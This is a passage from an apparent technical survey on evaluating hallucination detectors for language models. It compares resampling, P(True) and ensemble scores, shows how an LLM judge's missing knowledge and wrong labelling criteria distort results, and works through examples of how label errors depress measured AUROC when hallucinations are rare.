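On SimpleQA, resampling beat P(True) for all four generators, by 0.06 to 0.18. On BigMath, P(True) was better for three of the four, and it needs one extra call instead of ten. These generators judged their own answers, so the results are weak evidence about stronger outside judges. Chauhan's *DECK* tested several judges, and the weakest generator was the only one for which the best judge usually beat resampling.

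### When a combination beats its best member

Bouchard and Chauhan's ensemble is a weighted average of resampling scores, token probabilities and judge verdicts, with weights tuned on graded answers. They report that it typically outperforms the individual scores it combines. But for Gemini 1.0 Pro, its F1 was higher than that of the best single score on only one of the six datasets, GSM8K (0.62 to 0.58). It tied on two and was lower on three, by 0.04 on PopQA and 0.01 on the others. The ensemble was still a reasonable choice, because the best single score varied from dataset to dataset.

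Chauhan and colleagues found clearer gains. They trained four kinds of combination, including logistic regression and random forests, and the best one beat the best single score in 30 of 32 settings. The exceptions were Gemini 2.5 Flash on BigMath and GPT-4o mini on SimpleQA. They picked both the best combination and the best single score after seeing the test results, which biases the comparison less than picking only the combination that way would. Simple combinations often needed only 100 to 200 graded answers, though 100 answers from a model that is right 94% of the time contain only about six errors to learn from.

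Combining scores helps most when they detect different errors. On OpenR1-Math, another set of mathematics problems, the best combination without token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.79 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. P(True) alone had 0.86, and combining all the scores gave 0.90. On SimpleQA, where P(True) was weak, adding it and the token probabilities raised the AUROC by only 0.01. Adding these scores can also make a combination worse, as on HotpotQA, where the AUROC of the same model's best combination fell from 0.86 to 0.82. Combinations of token-probability scores alone beat their best single score in only 11 of 20 settings, probably because the scores are so similar.

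*Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (Li, Magesh and Veeravalli, 2025) combines resampling scores without learning weights. For each score, the method calculates roughly what share of known correct cases score at least as high as the new case. With three scores and a target false positive rate of 10%, it flags the new case if the smallest share is below about 1.8%, the second smallest is below 3.6%, or the largest is below 5.5%. If there are enough known correct cases and new correct cases resemble them, the false positive rate is very likely to stay under the target.

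Li, Magesh and Veeravalli did not include judges, and a judge's three-way verdict would fit this method poorly. If a judge replies "Incorrect" to 5% of correct answers, its share can never fall below 5%. Its verdict could then trigger a flag only when both other scores were also unusually high.

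## What a judge misses when it does not know the answer

A judge that works from memory can only compare an answer with the one it would have given, so it approves any error it would have made itself. Often the judge has learned nothing useful about the question. If a response says that a small town's library opened in 1911, the judge may have no reason to prefer 1911 to 1923. It can then only assess whether the answer looks correct, with a sensible date and confident wording, and most hallucinations do.

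"Know" and "believe" are shorthand here. A judge knows the answer to a question if it answers correctly when asked directly, and it believes whatever answer it gives consistently, true or false.

### Agreement with experts

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a judge's knowledge matters. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, spending about an hour on each. One question was how a two-year telephone lease that starts in April affects a company's accounts for that year. The correct expense is $7,875, which covers nine months. A response that gave the full-year figure of $10,500 would look just as professional.

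The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an older benchmark, MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three people graded each of the 1,200 responses. The researchers dropped the 14% of responses without a clear verdict, and five of the six models judged the rest. Each judge worked under three conditions: with no reference, with its own answer as the reference, and with a human-written reference.

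The table, from the study's 2026 revision, gives Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two graders always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. The margins of error range from 0.05 to 0.14, so small differences mean little.

| Judge | Could it answer the question? | No reference | Own answer | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
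| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | Yes | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Phi-4 | No | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | Yes | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | No | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

Without a reference, no judge agreed much with the experts on questions it had answered incorrectly. A human reference raised GPT-4o's agreement on the questions it had failed from 0.16 to 0.81. The responses in each row are the same throughout, so its agreement was low because it didn't know the answer, not because responses to hard questions are harder to grade.

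A weak judge with good references also beat a strong judge without them. Qwen2.5-7B, the smallest of the five, had a kappa of about 0.55 on both kinds of question when given human references. GPT-4o without references had a kappa of 0.46 on the questions it could answer and 0.16 on those it could not.

The judge needs a correct reference, but a person doesn't have to write it. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the five judges together had a kappa of 0.69 with human references and 0.61 with GPT-4o's own answers, which experts had verified. Kappa was 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with references that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. Krumdick and colleagues also found that 15 of the 40 GPT-4-written reference answers that came with the MT-Bench questions were wrong or had faulty reasoning.

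### Which way a judge errs when in doubt

Most studies find that a judge that doesn't know the answer errs towards approval. Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, tested judges in three languages and found that they tended to give wrong answers too much credit. Adding a reference answer reversed as many as 85% of the verdicts in some settings, and human grades for a subset generally supported the changes. The 85% is the most extreme result, so it is a poor guide to typical judges.

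*Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models as judges of answers from three mostly weaker models. On the multiple-choice set MMLU-Pro, the share of answers each judge approved was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that were correct. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, a project page from the National University of Singapore, reports the same tendency in 14 models that checked feedback on 366 faulty Python programs. Most of them almost always agreed with the feedback, right or wrong, and a model's general leaderboard rating did not predict how well it could reject bad feedback.

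Wording seems to account for some of this. In *From Calculation to Adjudication*, Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed judges pairs of solutions to mathematics problems and asked whether both, one or neither was correct. The researchers could predict 70% to 75% of the verdicts from simple features of the text, such as patterns in its grammar, without looking at the mathematics. When only one solution was correct, the judges favoured the one from the generally stronger model, and when the correct solution came from the weaker model, the judges' accuracy was often below 20%.

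A newer judge fits this pattern less closely. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026) used 755 questions about a type of solar cell, with answers computed from a database of 45,441 devices. Six systems built on Qwen3-14B produced 4,530 responses, of which 20.4% were correct. Three judges graded these responses when they were given the computed answer, the material each system had retrieved, or neither.

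| Judge | What it received | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Reference answer | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Retrieved material | 8.9% | 33.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Neither | 11.1% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | Reference answer | 10.3% | 16.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | Retrieved material | 30.1% | 40.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | Neither | 45.7% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Reference answer | 17.0% | 7.3% |
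| Qwen3-8B | Retrieved material | 25.6% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | Neither | 58.0% | 22.4% |

Without a reference or retrieved material, Opus 5.5 accepted few wrong answers but rejected nearly a third of the correct ones. It accepted 6% to 11% of the wrong answers from systems that searched text, but 46.6% of those from a system that queried the database. A wrong figure from a query looks like the result of a calculation, and this system also answered correctly more often than the others, 52.6% of the time.

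The small judges accepted wrong answers much more often. One of the six systems answered from memory alone and was right only 4.2% of the time. Qwen3-8B accepted 91.3% of that system's wrong answers, and without references both Qwen judges ranked the system best of the six.

### A worked case of shared ignorance

The questions a generator gets wrong tend to be obscure or misleading, and the judge often gets them wrong too, since models make many of the same errors. This overlap makes gaps in the judge's knowledge more harmful than they would be if they were spread randomly across questions.

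In this invented example, a generator gives 1,000 answers, of which 50 are wrong. The judge knows the answer to 92% of the questions the generator got right, but only 40% of those the generator got wrong. When the judge knows the answer, its verdict is correct 97% of the time. When it doesn't, it accepts 80% of both right and wrong answers. The table gives the average result.

| Generator's answer | Judge knows the answer? | Number | Accepted | Flagged |
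|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Yes | 874 | 847.8 | 26.2 |
| Correct | No | 76 | 60.8 | 15.2 |
| Wrong | Yes | 20 | 0.6 | 19.4 |
| Wrong | No | 30 | 24.0 | 6.0 |

The judge is right about 847.8 + 60.8 + 19.4 + 6.0 = 934 answers, or 93%, but a judge that accepted every answer would be right about 95%. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.40. The judge catches 25.4 of the 50 hallucinations, or 51%, and 24 of the 24.6 it misses are on questions it couldn't answer.

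The usual ways of testing a judge can hide this weakness. Suppose a developer takes questions the generator answered correctly, plants a false answer in each, and counts how many the judge flags. The judge knows the answers to 92% of these questions, so it catches 0.92 × 0.97 + 0.08 × 0.20, or 91%, of the planted answers. The same judge catches 51% of the generator's own errors. Recall on those errors is the figure that matters, so a developer should collect as many of them as possible and report the judge's recall on them separately.

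The 97% is probably too high. Lin and colleagues found that on MMLU-Pro, even strong judges such as Llama 3.1 405B scored only about 60% on wrong answers to questions they had answered correctly themselves. If the judge in the example caught only 60% of the errors on questions it could answer, it would flag 18 of the 50 hallucinations instead of 25.

### When the judge contradicts the reference

A reference answer helps only if the judge uses it. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang et al., 2026) tests this by replacing correct references with false ones. In one example, the reference for a question about a goalkeeper is "Gianluigi Buffon". A random swap replaces him with another person from the same question set, such as "Joyce John II", who isn't a footballer. A plausible swap uses another goalkeeper, Jens Lehmann. The judge's task is to grade each response against whatever reference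 it receives, so it should accept an answer that matches the false reference and reject the true one.

The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts on SciQ, the set of science questions. Half of the answers matched the reference, so a judge that rejected every answer would score 50%.

| Judge | True reference | Random swap | True reference | Plausible swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0 | 36.2 | 92.0 | 78.8 |
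| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6 | 49.3 | 91.7 | 72.6 |
| Qwen-3-30B with reasoning | 99.0 | 85.2 | 99.2 | 95.7 |
| GPT-4o | 98.5 | 49.8 | 99.1 | 77.1 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 95.3 | 99.4 | 98.1 |

GPT-4o's score fell from 98.5% to 49.8% with random swaps of the reference answer. Judges' most common error was rejecting an answer that matched the false reference. Rejecting every answer would have scored higher than Llama-3.3-70B's 36.2%, so that model must also have approved the true answer, against its instructions, at least 28% of the time. GPT-5's score fell by only 2.3 points.

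Judges seem to override a reference because it contradicts something they have learned firmly. They did so more often for facts that never change than for facts that change quickly, which a model is less likely to have learned firmly. Larger models were not reliably better. Telling GPT-4o more explicitly to follow the reference reduced its loss on SciQ from 48.7 points to 34.1, but asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2. The reasoning version of Qwen-3-30B did far better than the ordinary one, so training a model to reason may help even though prompting GPT-4o to reason did not.

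Random swaps are an extreme test, and it is somewhat sensible for a judge to reject Joyce John II as a goalkeeper. The practical danger is that a judge's false belief will override a true reference. This seems less common in Lee and colleagues' data. They took questions that a judge had answered wrongly and had it grade responses twice, first against the true reference and then against its own wrong answer. It was about equally accurate both times. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024), an earlier study of judges with references, similarly reports that models gave accurate verdicts even on questions they had first answered wrongly. Most wrong answers are probably guesses that a model readily gives up, unlike its beliefs about basic science.

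### Favouring its own answers

Models often rate their own answers too highly. Krumdick and colleagues found that judges accepted their own wrong responses more often than those of other models, with every type of reference. The difference was largest when the judge had no reference or used its own answer as the reference. The second result is expected, because the judge is comparing a model's answer with another attempt by the same model.

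Much of the preference that LLM judges show for their own answers arises because they don't know the correct answer. A model that answers a question wrongly is usually also a poor judge of any answer to it, whoever wrote it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) allowed for this by measuring how uncertain judges were when neither answer was their own. On average, that uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference measured in four earlier studies, and half of the results were no longer statistically significant once it was taken into account. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that harmful self-preference, in which a judge prefers its own wrong answer, persisted mainly on tasks that the judge itself performed badly, and that long reasoning before the verdict reduced it.

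Using a different model as the judge therefore removes only part of the problem. In the solar cell study, Qwen3-14B graded answers from systems built on Qwen3-14B itself. It still accepted fewer of the wrong answers than the smaller Qwen3-8B did when neither judge had a reference or retrieved material.

### Where checking is easier than answering

A judge can miss errors on factual questions it couldn't answer itself, because these questions generally lack an easy way to check an answer. Many other problems are easier to check than to solve. For example, finding the factors of 8,633 takes some work, but anyone can multiply 89 by 97 to confirm the result.

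A response is easier to check when it or the question contains the information needed to test it. A judge can substitute a solution back into its equation, run a program on test cases, or compare a seating plan with the rules of a puzzle. It can also reject some factual answers without knowing the right one. If a response names someone as the signer of a treaty that was signed ten years before that person was born, the judge needs only the two dates. But "the library opened in 1911" contains nothing to test, so checking it takes the same knowledge as answering the question.

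Recognising the right answer may still be easier than recalling it. Krumdick and colleagues also showed judges one correct and one wrong response and asked which was correct. GPT-4o had a kappa of 0.30 on questions it had itself answered wrongly, compared with 0.16 when it judged responses singly. Llama 3.3 70B had 0.39 and 0.13. Phi-4 did no better than chance on either task. Even the better results are far below those with a human reference, and a detector rarely has one correct and one wrong response to compare.

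Long mathematical solutions are harder to judge than the factoring example, because the judge has to follow every step. The best judge that Stephan and colleagues tested, Llama 3.1 70B, was right on 90% of pairs of solutions to school problems but only 61% of pairs for competition problems. The leading judges recognised more than 95% of the pairs in which both solutions were correct, and did worst when both were wrong. Having the judge solve the problem itself and taking the majority answer among the three solutions worked better. These models date from 2024, and current reasoning models solve such problems much more easily, so the percentages are out of date. These tests can't show whether harder problems now produce the same pattern.

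For individual questions, the link between answering a question and judging answers to it is weaker than the worked case assumes. Lin and colleagues measured the correlation between a judge's success at the two tasks, controlling for whether the answer under review was correct. It was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 combinations of judge and question set, and never above 0.5, so a judge can fail on a question it knows or succeed on one it doesn't. Krumdick and colleagues' results are more clear-cut, perhaps because their questions need long answers that few models would get right by luck.

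### Giving the judge what it lacks

Giving the judge a correct reference answer is the most effective remedy, and it helps weak judges most. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) reports that, when the task was to pick the better of two responses, references raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points and Qwen2.5-72B's by 5.2. A detector in use has no reference for most questions, but a developer can build a test set with references and verify answers in advance for questions that users ask often.

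References help less when many different answers are acceptable. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), the small decision model Kev-4B reached 88% accuracy at picking the correct answer from a pair when it had a reference. On a test of following precise instructions, where many different responses can be right, its accuracy was 28% with a reference and 50% with a checklist. A reference can also make a judge too strict. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge with official answers to legal questions accepted about 3% of the responses that people considered wrong, but rejected 15% of those they considered right. Some of those it rejected were accurate but less specific than the official answer.

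Retrieval gives the judge documents in place of a reference. It works well when a short passage is enough to check the claim. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, ran three judges on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of claims with source documents. Providing the documents raised the judges' balanced accuracy from 57–59% to 78–80%. The most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, but using a more expensive judge did not make up for missing documents. The documents were bound to help, because the dataset's labels record whether the source supports each claim. The judges also received the right documents, and in another of the paper's tests, a plausible but wrong document increased false alarms.

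Retrieval helped the judges of solar cell answers much less. Giving Opus 5.5 up to eight passages raised its kappa only from 0.56 to 0.58. Many of the questions asked for a median, a count or a trend over many publications, which a few passages cannot confirm. When a system had queried the database, the judge also received the query and its result, which reduced the share of wrong answers it accepted from 46.6% to 26.0%. With the query, the judge could spot errors of method, such as using an average when the question asked for a median. For questions like these, computing the answer separately is safer than looking for a passage that contains it.

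If there is nothing to retrieve, the judge can answer the question first and use its own answer as the reference, which is essentially a cross-model check with one sample from each model. Lin and colleagues found that this improved verdicts on MMLU-Pro for judges that could answer more than half of the questions, but they warn that a judge may reject a correct answer because it differs from the judge's own wrong answer. In the worked case, suppose the judge's answers match the generator's on half of the 30 hallucinated questions that the judge doesn't know. A strict comparison then catches the 15 errors where the two wrong answers differ, instead of 6. But it also flags all 76 correct answers to questions the judge doesn't know, instead of 15.

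A second judge from another company can help if its knowledge differs from the first's. In the worked case, if the second judge is as good as the first, their errors are independent, and the system flags an answer when either judge marks it wrong, recall rises from 51% to 76% and false alarms rise from 41 to 81. Real judges share some errors, so the gain would be smaller. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three language models repeated a decision model's wrong verdicts on medical responses 55.8% of the time, about twice the 27.5% expected if their errors were independent. Taking the middle verdict of the three helped little against another decision model's confident mistakes, matching its wrong verdict in 73 of 84 cases. Those judges were applying grading criteria, and the overlap on plain factual questions may differ.

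Allowing the judge to abstain could help most of all, if it can tell when it doesn't know the answer. In the worked case, a judge that abstained whenever it didn't know would pass 106 answers to a human reviewer, and 30 of them (28%) would be hallucinations, compared with 5% of all answers. A careful reviewer would find those 30, and the judge would flag another 19, so the system would catch 49 of the 50 hallucinations. If the judge abstained in only half of those cases, the reviewer would read 53 answers and the system would catch about 37 hallucinations.

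There is little evidence on how reliably real judges abstain when they don't know the answer. Krumdick and colleagues required their judges to choose between "correct" and "incorrect", so their study doesn't test this. The judges that Li, Miao and colleagues tested without references or evidence reported an average confidence above 0.9 while doing little better than chance, which suggests that a judge's stated confidence is a poor basis for abstaining. A developer could instead ask the judge the original question several times and assume it doesn't know the answer if its responses disagree. That would catch guesses but miss false beliefs, because the judge would give the same wrong answer each time, just as a resampling check misses repeated errors. Either method is easy to test on questions with known answers, by counting how often the judge abstains on the ones it answers wrongly.

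## Making the labels a detector is tested on

To calculate a detector's AUROC, researchers first have to label each answer in the test set as correct or hallucinated. They seldom do this by hand. Usually a model answers questions from a dataset such as TriviaQA, and an automatic labeller compares each answer with the dataset's short reference answer. The labeller may be a formula that counts shared words or an LLM judge that is given both texts. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) lists the labelling methods of 14 studies, of which only two, including SelfCheckGPT, relied on human labels. The detector isn't given the reference answer, but its measured performance depends on the labeller's mistakes as well as its own.

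### Labels from word overlap

ROUGE-L, a formula for grading summaries, is one of the most widely used labellers. It finds the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in the answer and the reference. Dividing the length of that series by the number of words in the answer gives the precision, and dividing it by the number of words in the reference gives the recall. The score is usually the harmonic mean of the two. If the score falls below a threshold, often 0.3 or 0.5, the answer counts as hallucinated.

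This works badly when the reference is a single word. *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about the year *Pride and Prejudice* was published. The reference is "1813", and the model answers, "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." Only one of the answer's 12 words matches, so this correct answer scores 2/13, or 0.15, and counts as hallucinated. With a one-word reference, any correct answer longer than five words scores below 0.3. However, the wrong answer "23 episodes" scores 0.5 against the reference "24 episodes" and counts as correct.

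Janiak and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B answer questions from three datasets. They labelled the answers once with ROUGE-L at a threshold of 0.3 and once with an LLM judge, GPT-4o mini, which compared each answer with the reference. Mistral answered 7.8% of the NQ-Open questions correctly according to ROUGE-L and 39.0% according to the judge. At least a third of the answers that ROUGE-L marked as hallucinated were therefore correct according to the judge.

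Three people also graded 200 of Mistral's answers, chosen to include many on which the two labellers disagreed. They agreed with 40% of ROUGE-L's hallucination labels and 74% of the judge's. ROUGE-L would probably do better on a random sample, but the judge was clearly closer to the human grades. In *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also found, across 37 models, that automatic measures of hallucination often disagreed with people and that grading by GPT-4 gave the best overall results.

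The table shows each detector's AUROC under the two sets of labels, averaged over the three datasets. Perplexity uses the token probabilities of one answer, and length-normalised entropy uses those of several samples. EigenScore, effective rank and LogDet use the generator's hidden states.

| Detector | Llama, ROUGE-L labels | Llama, judge labels | Mistral, ROUGE-L labels | Mistral, judge labels |
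|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| EigenScore | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Effective rank | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| LogDet | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Answer length alone | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.91 | 0.64 |

All six detectors scored lower on Mistral's answers, but three of them scored slightly higher on Llama's. The largest drop on a single dataset was for perplexity on NQ-Open with Mistral, from 0.852 to 0.584. The paper reports this as a 45.9% drop, but that is relative to the lower score. Relative to the original score, the drop is 31%.

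### Answer length as a detector

The last row of the table helps explain these falls. Under ROUGE-L labels, answer length was a better detector than any of the six detectors tested, because ROUGE-L marks long answers as hallucinated whether or not they are true. A detector whose scores rise with length looks more accurate when it matches those mistakes. EigenScore is one such detector, and its scores correlate with length at 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral. Janiak and colleagues also duplicated the sentences in Mistral's answers, which added no claims. On NQ-Open, four repetitions raised the AUROC they measured from 0.85 to 0.96.

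Wrong answers still tended to be longer under the judge's labels, so length remained somewhat informative. Janiak and colleagues slightly overstate this in their introduction when they say that simple length measures rival or exceed detectors like semantic entropy. Averaged over the three datasets, semantic entropy beat the best length measure by 0.02 to 0.08, depending on the model and the prompt. The other detectors did less well, and several did worse than a token count. Anyone proposing a new detector should report the AUROC of answer length alongside the detector's own.

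Refusals may partly explain why response length works as a detector. Janiak and colleagues count them as hallucinations, and a polite refusal is usually longer than a name or a date. When the prompt included five example answers, Llama refused 692 of the 3,610 NQ-Open questions, and these refusals made up about 27% of the responses labeled as hallucinations. *CHORD* (2026), a study of cross-model detection, groups abstentions with correct answers, so the two studies give the same reply opposite labels. *CHORD*'s choice is better if a hallucination has to be something presented as fact.

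### Random mistakes and shared mistakes

A labeller's mistakes do the least harm to a comparison of detectors when they are random. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, prove that if the mistakes are unrelated to a detector's scores, they pull its AUROC towards 0.5. They pull every detector by the same proportion, so the ranking should survive in a large enough test. Ielanskyi and colleagues give a formula for labels that flip at random with probability p:

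observed AUROC = true AUROC × (1 − 2p) + p

On a test set where half the answers are wrong and 10% of labels flip, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.85 appears to have 0.78, and one with 0.75 appears to have 0.70.

Mistakes that the labeller and the detector share are worse, because they can change how detectors rank. Santilli and colleagues tested eight detection methods with seven labellers and found that answer length was competitive under labels based on word overlap but came last under labels from an LLM judge. Other shared factors are harder to find. Rare words, for example, might raise a detector's uncertainty score and also reduce the overlap with the reference answer.

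Researchers can also make their own method look better by choosing which labeller to use. Ielanskyi and colleagues measured how often each method ranked among the top three, first under an average of several judges and then under whichever labeller suited it best. The rate rose from 31% to 56% for answer length, and from 12.5% to 50% for the lowest token probability. They recommend calculating a detector's AUROC under several judges and prompts and averaging the results. As a rule of thumb, using four judges halves the random variation in the estimate.

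### Unsupported or false

A judge that has the reference can still produce bad labels if its prompt defines hallucination wrongly. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) turns the distinction between faithfulness and factuality into two labelling criteria. Under reference faithfulness, an answer is hallucinated if it makes any claim the reference does not support. Under factual correctness, it is hallucinated only if it contradicts the reference or includes a false specific detail, such as a name or date.

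Suppose the question is about the capital of France and the reference is "Paris".

| Answer | Contains an unsupported claim? | Contains a false claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | No | No |
| Paris, which lies on the Seine | Yes | No |
| Paris, founded in 1887 | Yes | Yes |
| Lyon | Yes | Yes |

The criteria disagree only about the second answer, which is right and adds a true detail. Chatbots often give answers like this. One model in the study was asked which city the River Yarra flows through. It said Melbourne and added that Melbourne is the capital of Victoria. The reference answer was only "Melbourne", so a judge applying the first criterion marked the model's answer as hallucinated.

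The study used 300 questions from TriviaQA, HotpotQA and TruthfulQA, which is designed to elicit common misconceptions. Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B each answered every question. One person labelled the 900 answers for factual correctness, looking up details that the reference didn't settle, and marked 401 as hallucinated and 499 as not hallucinated.

Seven judges then labelled the same answers under two prompts. The original prompt defined a hallucination as any claim that the reference contradicted or did not support, and told the judge not to use outside knowledge. Under the corrected prompt, information missing from the reference counted as a hallucination only if it was false. The table pools the three generators, and each pair of figures gives the result for the original prompt first.

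| Judge | Agreement with human labels (kappa) | Correct answers marked as hallucinated | Hallucinated answers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.21 → 0.73 | 76% → 15% | 1% → 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.72 → 0.75 | 17% → 11% | 11% → 14% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.43 → 0.72 | 51% → 12% | 4% → 16% |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.52 → 0.65 | 34% → 13% | 12% → 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.47 → 0.57 | 36% → 10% | 15% → 34% |
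| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.31 → 0.51 | 56% → 19% | 12% → 30% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.29 → 0.32 | 43% → 5% | 27% → 65% |

Although GPT-5.4 was one of the two strongest judges in the study, it gave the worst labels under the original prompt, marking 144 of Mistral's 147 correct answers as hallucinated. It seems to have been following the prompt, which told it to reject anything the reference didn't support. Claude Opus 4.7 received the same instruction but mostly accepted unsupported details when they were true. Valjakka and colleagues don't know why the two models differed, but with the corrected prompt the models gave labels of similar quality. A developer who had tried only Claude might never have noticed the fault in the original prompt.

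The correction also made every judge miss more hallucinations. When a response adds a detail that isn't in the reference, the judge has to rely on its own memory to decide whether the detail is true. For Llama-3-8B, the new misses nearly cancelled out the gain.

Two further experiments support the view that the definition caused most of the false positives. The corrected prompt was longer and included a decision tree, so Valjakka and colleagues also tested GPT-5-mini with a short version that changed only the definition. This raised kappa from 0.41 to 0.71, and adding the decision tree raised it only to 0.74. They then took 138 answers that two people had found free of hallucination and deleted everything but the core answer. Under the original prompt, the share that GPT-5-mini marked as hallucinated fell from 53% to 23%, so added detail explains more than half of those false positives.

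Every corrected judge except Llama-3-8B did better than the non-judge labellers. One of those labellers, an NLI model that required the reference to entail the whole answer, marked 94% of the correct answers as hallucinated. Another, ROUGE-L with thresholds tuned on human labels, missed about half of the hallucinations. The tuned thresholds were between 0.03 and 0.07, low enough to pass wrong answers that share a word or two with the reference. ROUGE-L made the opposite error in Janiak and colleagues' test because the threshold there was 0.3, which fails long correct answers.

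Longer answers were harder for every judge to label. With the corrected prompt, the three best judges disagreed with the human labels on 4% to 5% of answers of up to 32 tokens, but on 18% to 19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more. Many current chatbots write answers far longer than 96 tokens.

### Why label errors matter more when hallucinations are rare

In these studies, a large share of the answers were hallucinated, which hides much of the damage that false positives do when most answers are correct. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and that a labeller marks 90% of the wrong answers and 5% of the correct ones as hallucinated. On average, it marks 45 answers correctly and 47.5 wrongly, so about 51% of its positive labels are false.

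A perfect detector would flag the 50 wrong answers and nothing else. The labels mark about 92 answers as hallucinations, and the detector flags 45 of those, so its measured recall is 49%. Its measured precision is 90%, because the labeller marked five of the 50 wrong answers as correct. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of wrong answers.

| Wrong answers per 1,000 | Positive labels | Share of positive labels that are false | Apparent recall of a perfect detector | Apparent AUROC of a perfect detector |
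|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 475 | 5% | 95% | 0.93 |
| 200 | 220 | 18% | 82% | 0.90 |
| 50 | 92.5 | 51% | 49% | 0.74 |
| 10 | 58.5 | 85% | 15% | 0.58 |

The labeller is equally good in every row. With fewer wrong answers there are more correct ones for it to mislabel, and its false positives swamp the true ones. The AUROC column follows from Santilli and colleagues' formula, which simplifies to

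observed AUROC − 0.5 = (true AUROC − 0.5) × (A + B − 1)

where A is the share of positive labels that are true and B is the share of negative labels that are true. With 50 wrong answers, A is 0.49 and B is 0.99, so the factor is 0.48 and a perfect detector loses more than half of its lead over chance.

This happens when the labeller's mistakes are random. A detector that makes the same mistakes as the labeller can score higher than a perfect detector. In the example with 50 wrong answers, a detector that flagged exactly the answers the labeller marked as wrong would get a perfect score, although more than half of its flags would be false alarms.

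Real labellers may be worse than the one in the example. Claude Opus 4.7 with the corrected prompt had the highest pooled agreement with the human labels. At its error rates, it would label about 146 of 1,000 answers as hallucinations when only 50 were, and 71% of those 146 labels would be false. The 71% is a rough guide, because some of the disagreements may be errors in the human labels and the error rates could differ for answers from a stronger generator.

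### Checking the labeller

Before labeling responses automatically, a developer should write down what counts as a hallucination, including how to label refusals and true details that the reference doesn't mention. The judge's prompt and the instructions for human annotators should both use this definition. If the annotators apply the same wrong criterion as the judge, their agreement with it is no evidence that the labels are right.

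Two people should then label a sample of answers independently, without seeing the automatic labels, and settle their disagreements. The sample should come from the generator and the kind of questions the detector will face. The number of labels needed depends on how rare hallucinations are. In Valjakka and colleagues' study, a second person labelled 300 of the answers and agreed with the first on 271, for a kappa of 0.81. That is good agreement, but the 29 disputed answers are nearly 10% of the sample. If only 5% of answers were hallucinated, disputes at that rate would outnumber the hallucinations.

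The developer can now compare the labeller with the settled human labels and report two rates: the share of hallucinated answers it misses and the share of correct answers it marks as hallucinated. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses a human-labelled sample in this way to estimate how often a judge is right about each class. Overall agreement isn't enough because it doesn't show which kind of mistake the labeller makes. In *HALP* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, GPT-4's labels matched the human consensus on 97% of 200 examples. A labeller with that accuracy would make 30 mistakes on 1,000 answers. If 50 of those answers were hallucinated, it would find all 50 if every mistake were a false positive, but only 20 if every mistake were a miss.

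The two rates need to be measured again for each generator. With the corrected prompt, GPT-5-mini marked 6% of Gemma's correct answers as hallucinated, 9% of Llama's and 22% of Mistral's. Assuming one rate for all three models would have biased the comparison against Mistral. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against sharing error rates between models without evidence that they match, and recommends reporting confidence intervals. The labeller should also be a different model from any judge in the detector, or the two will make some of the same mistakes.

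When hallucinations are rare, people can correct many of the wrong labels by hand. In the example with 50 wrong answers, the labeller marks only about 92 answers as hallucinated, few enough for someone to check them all and correct the 47 or so that are mislabelled. The five hallucinations that the labeller missed would remain among the more than 900 answers marked correct.

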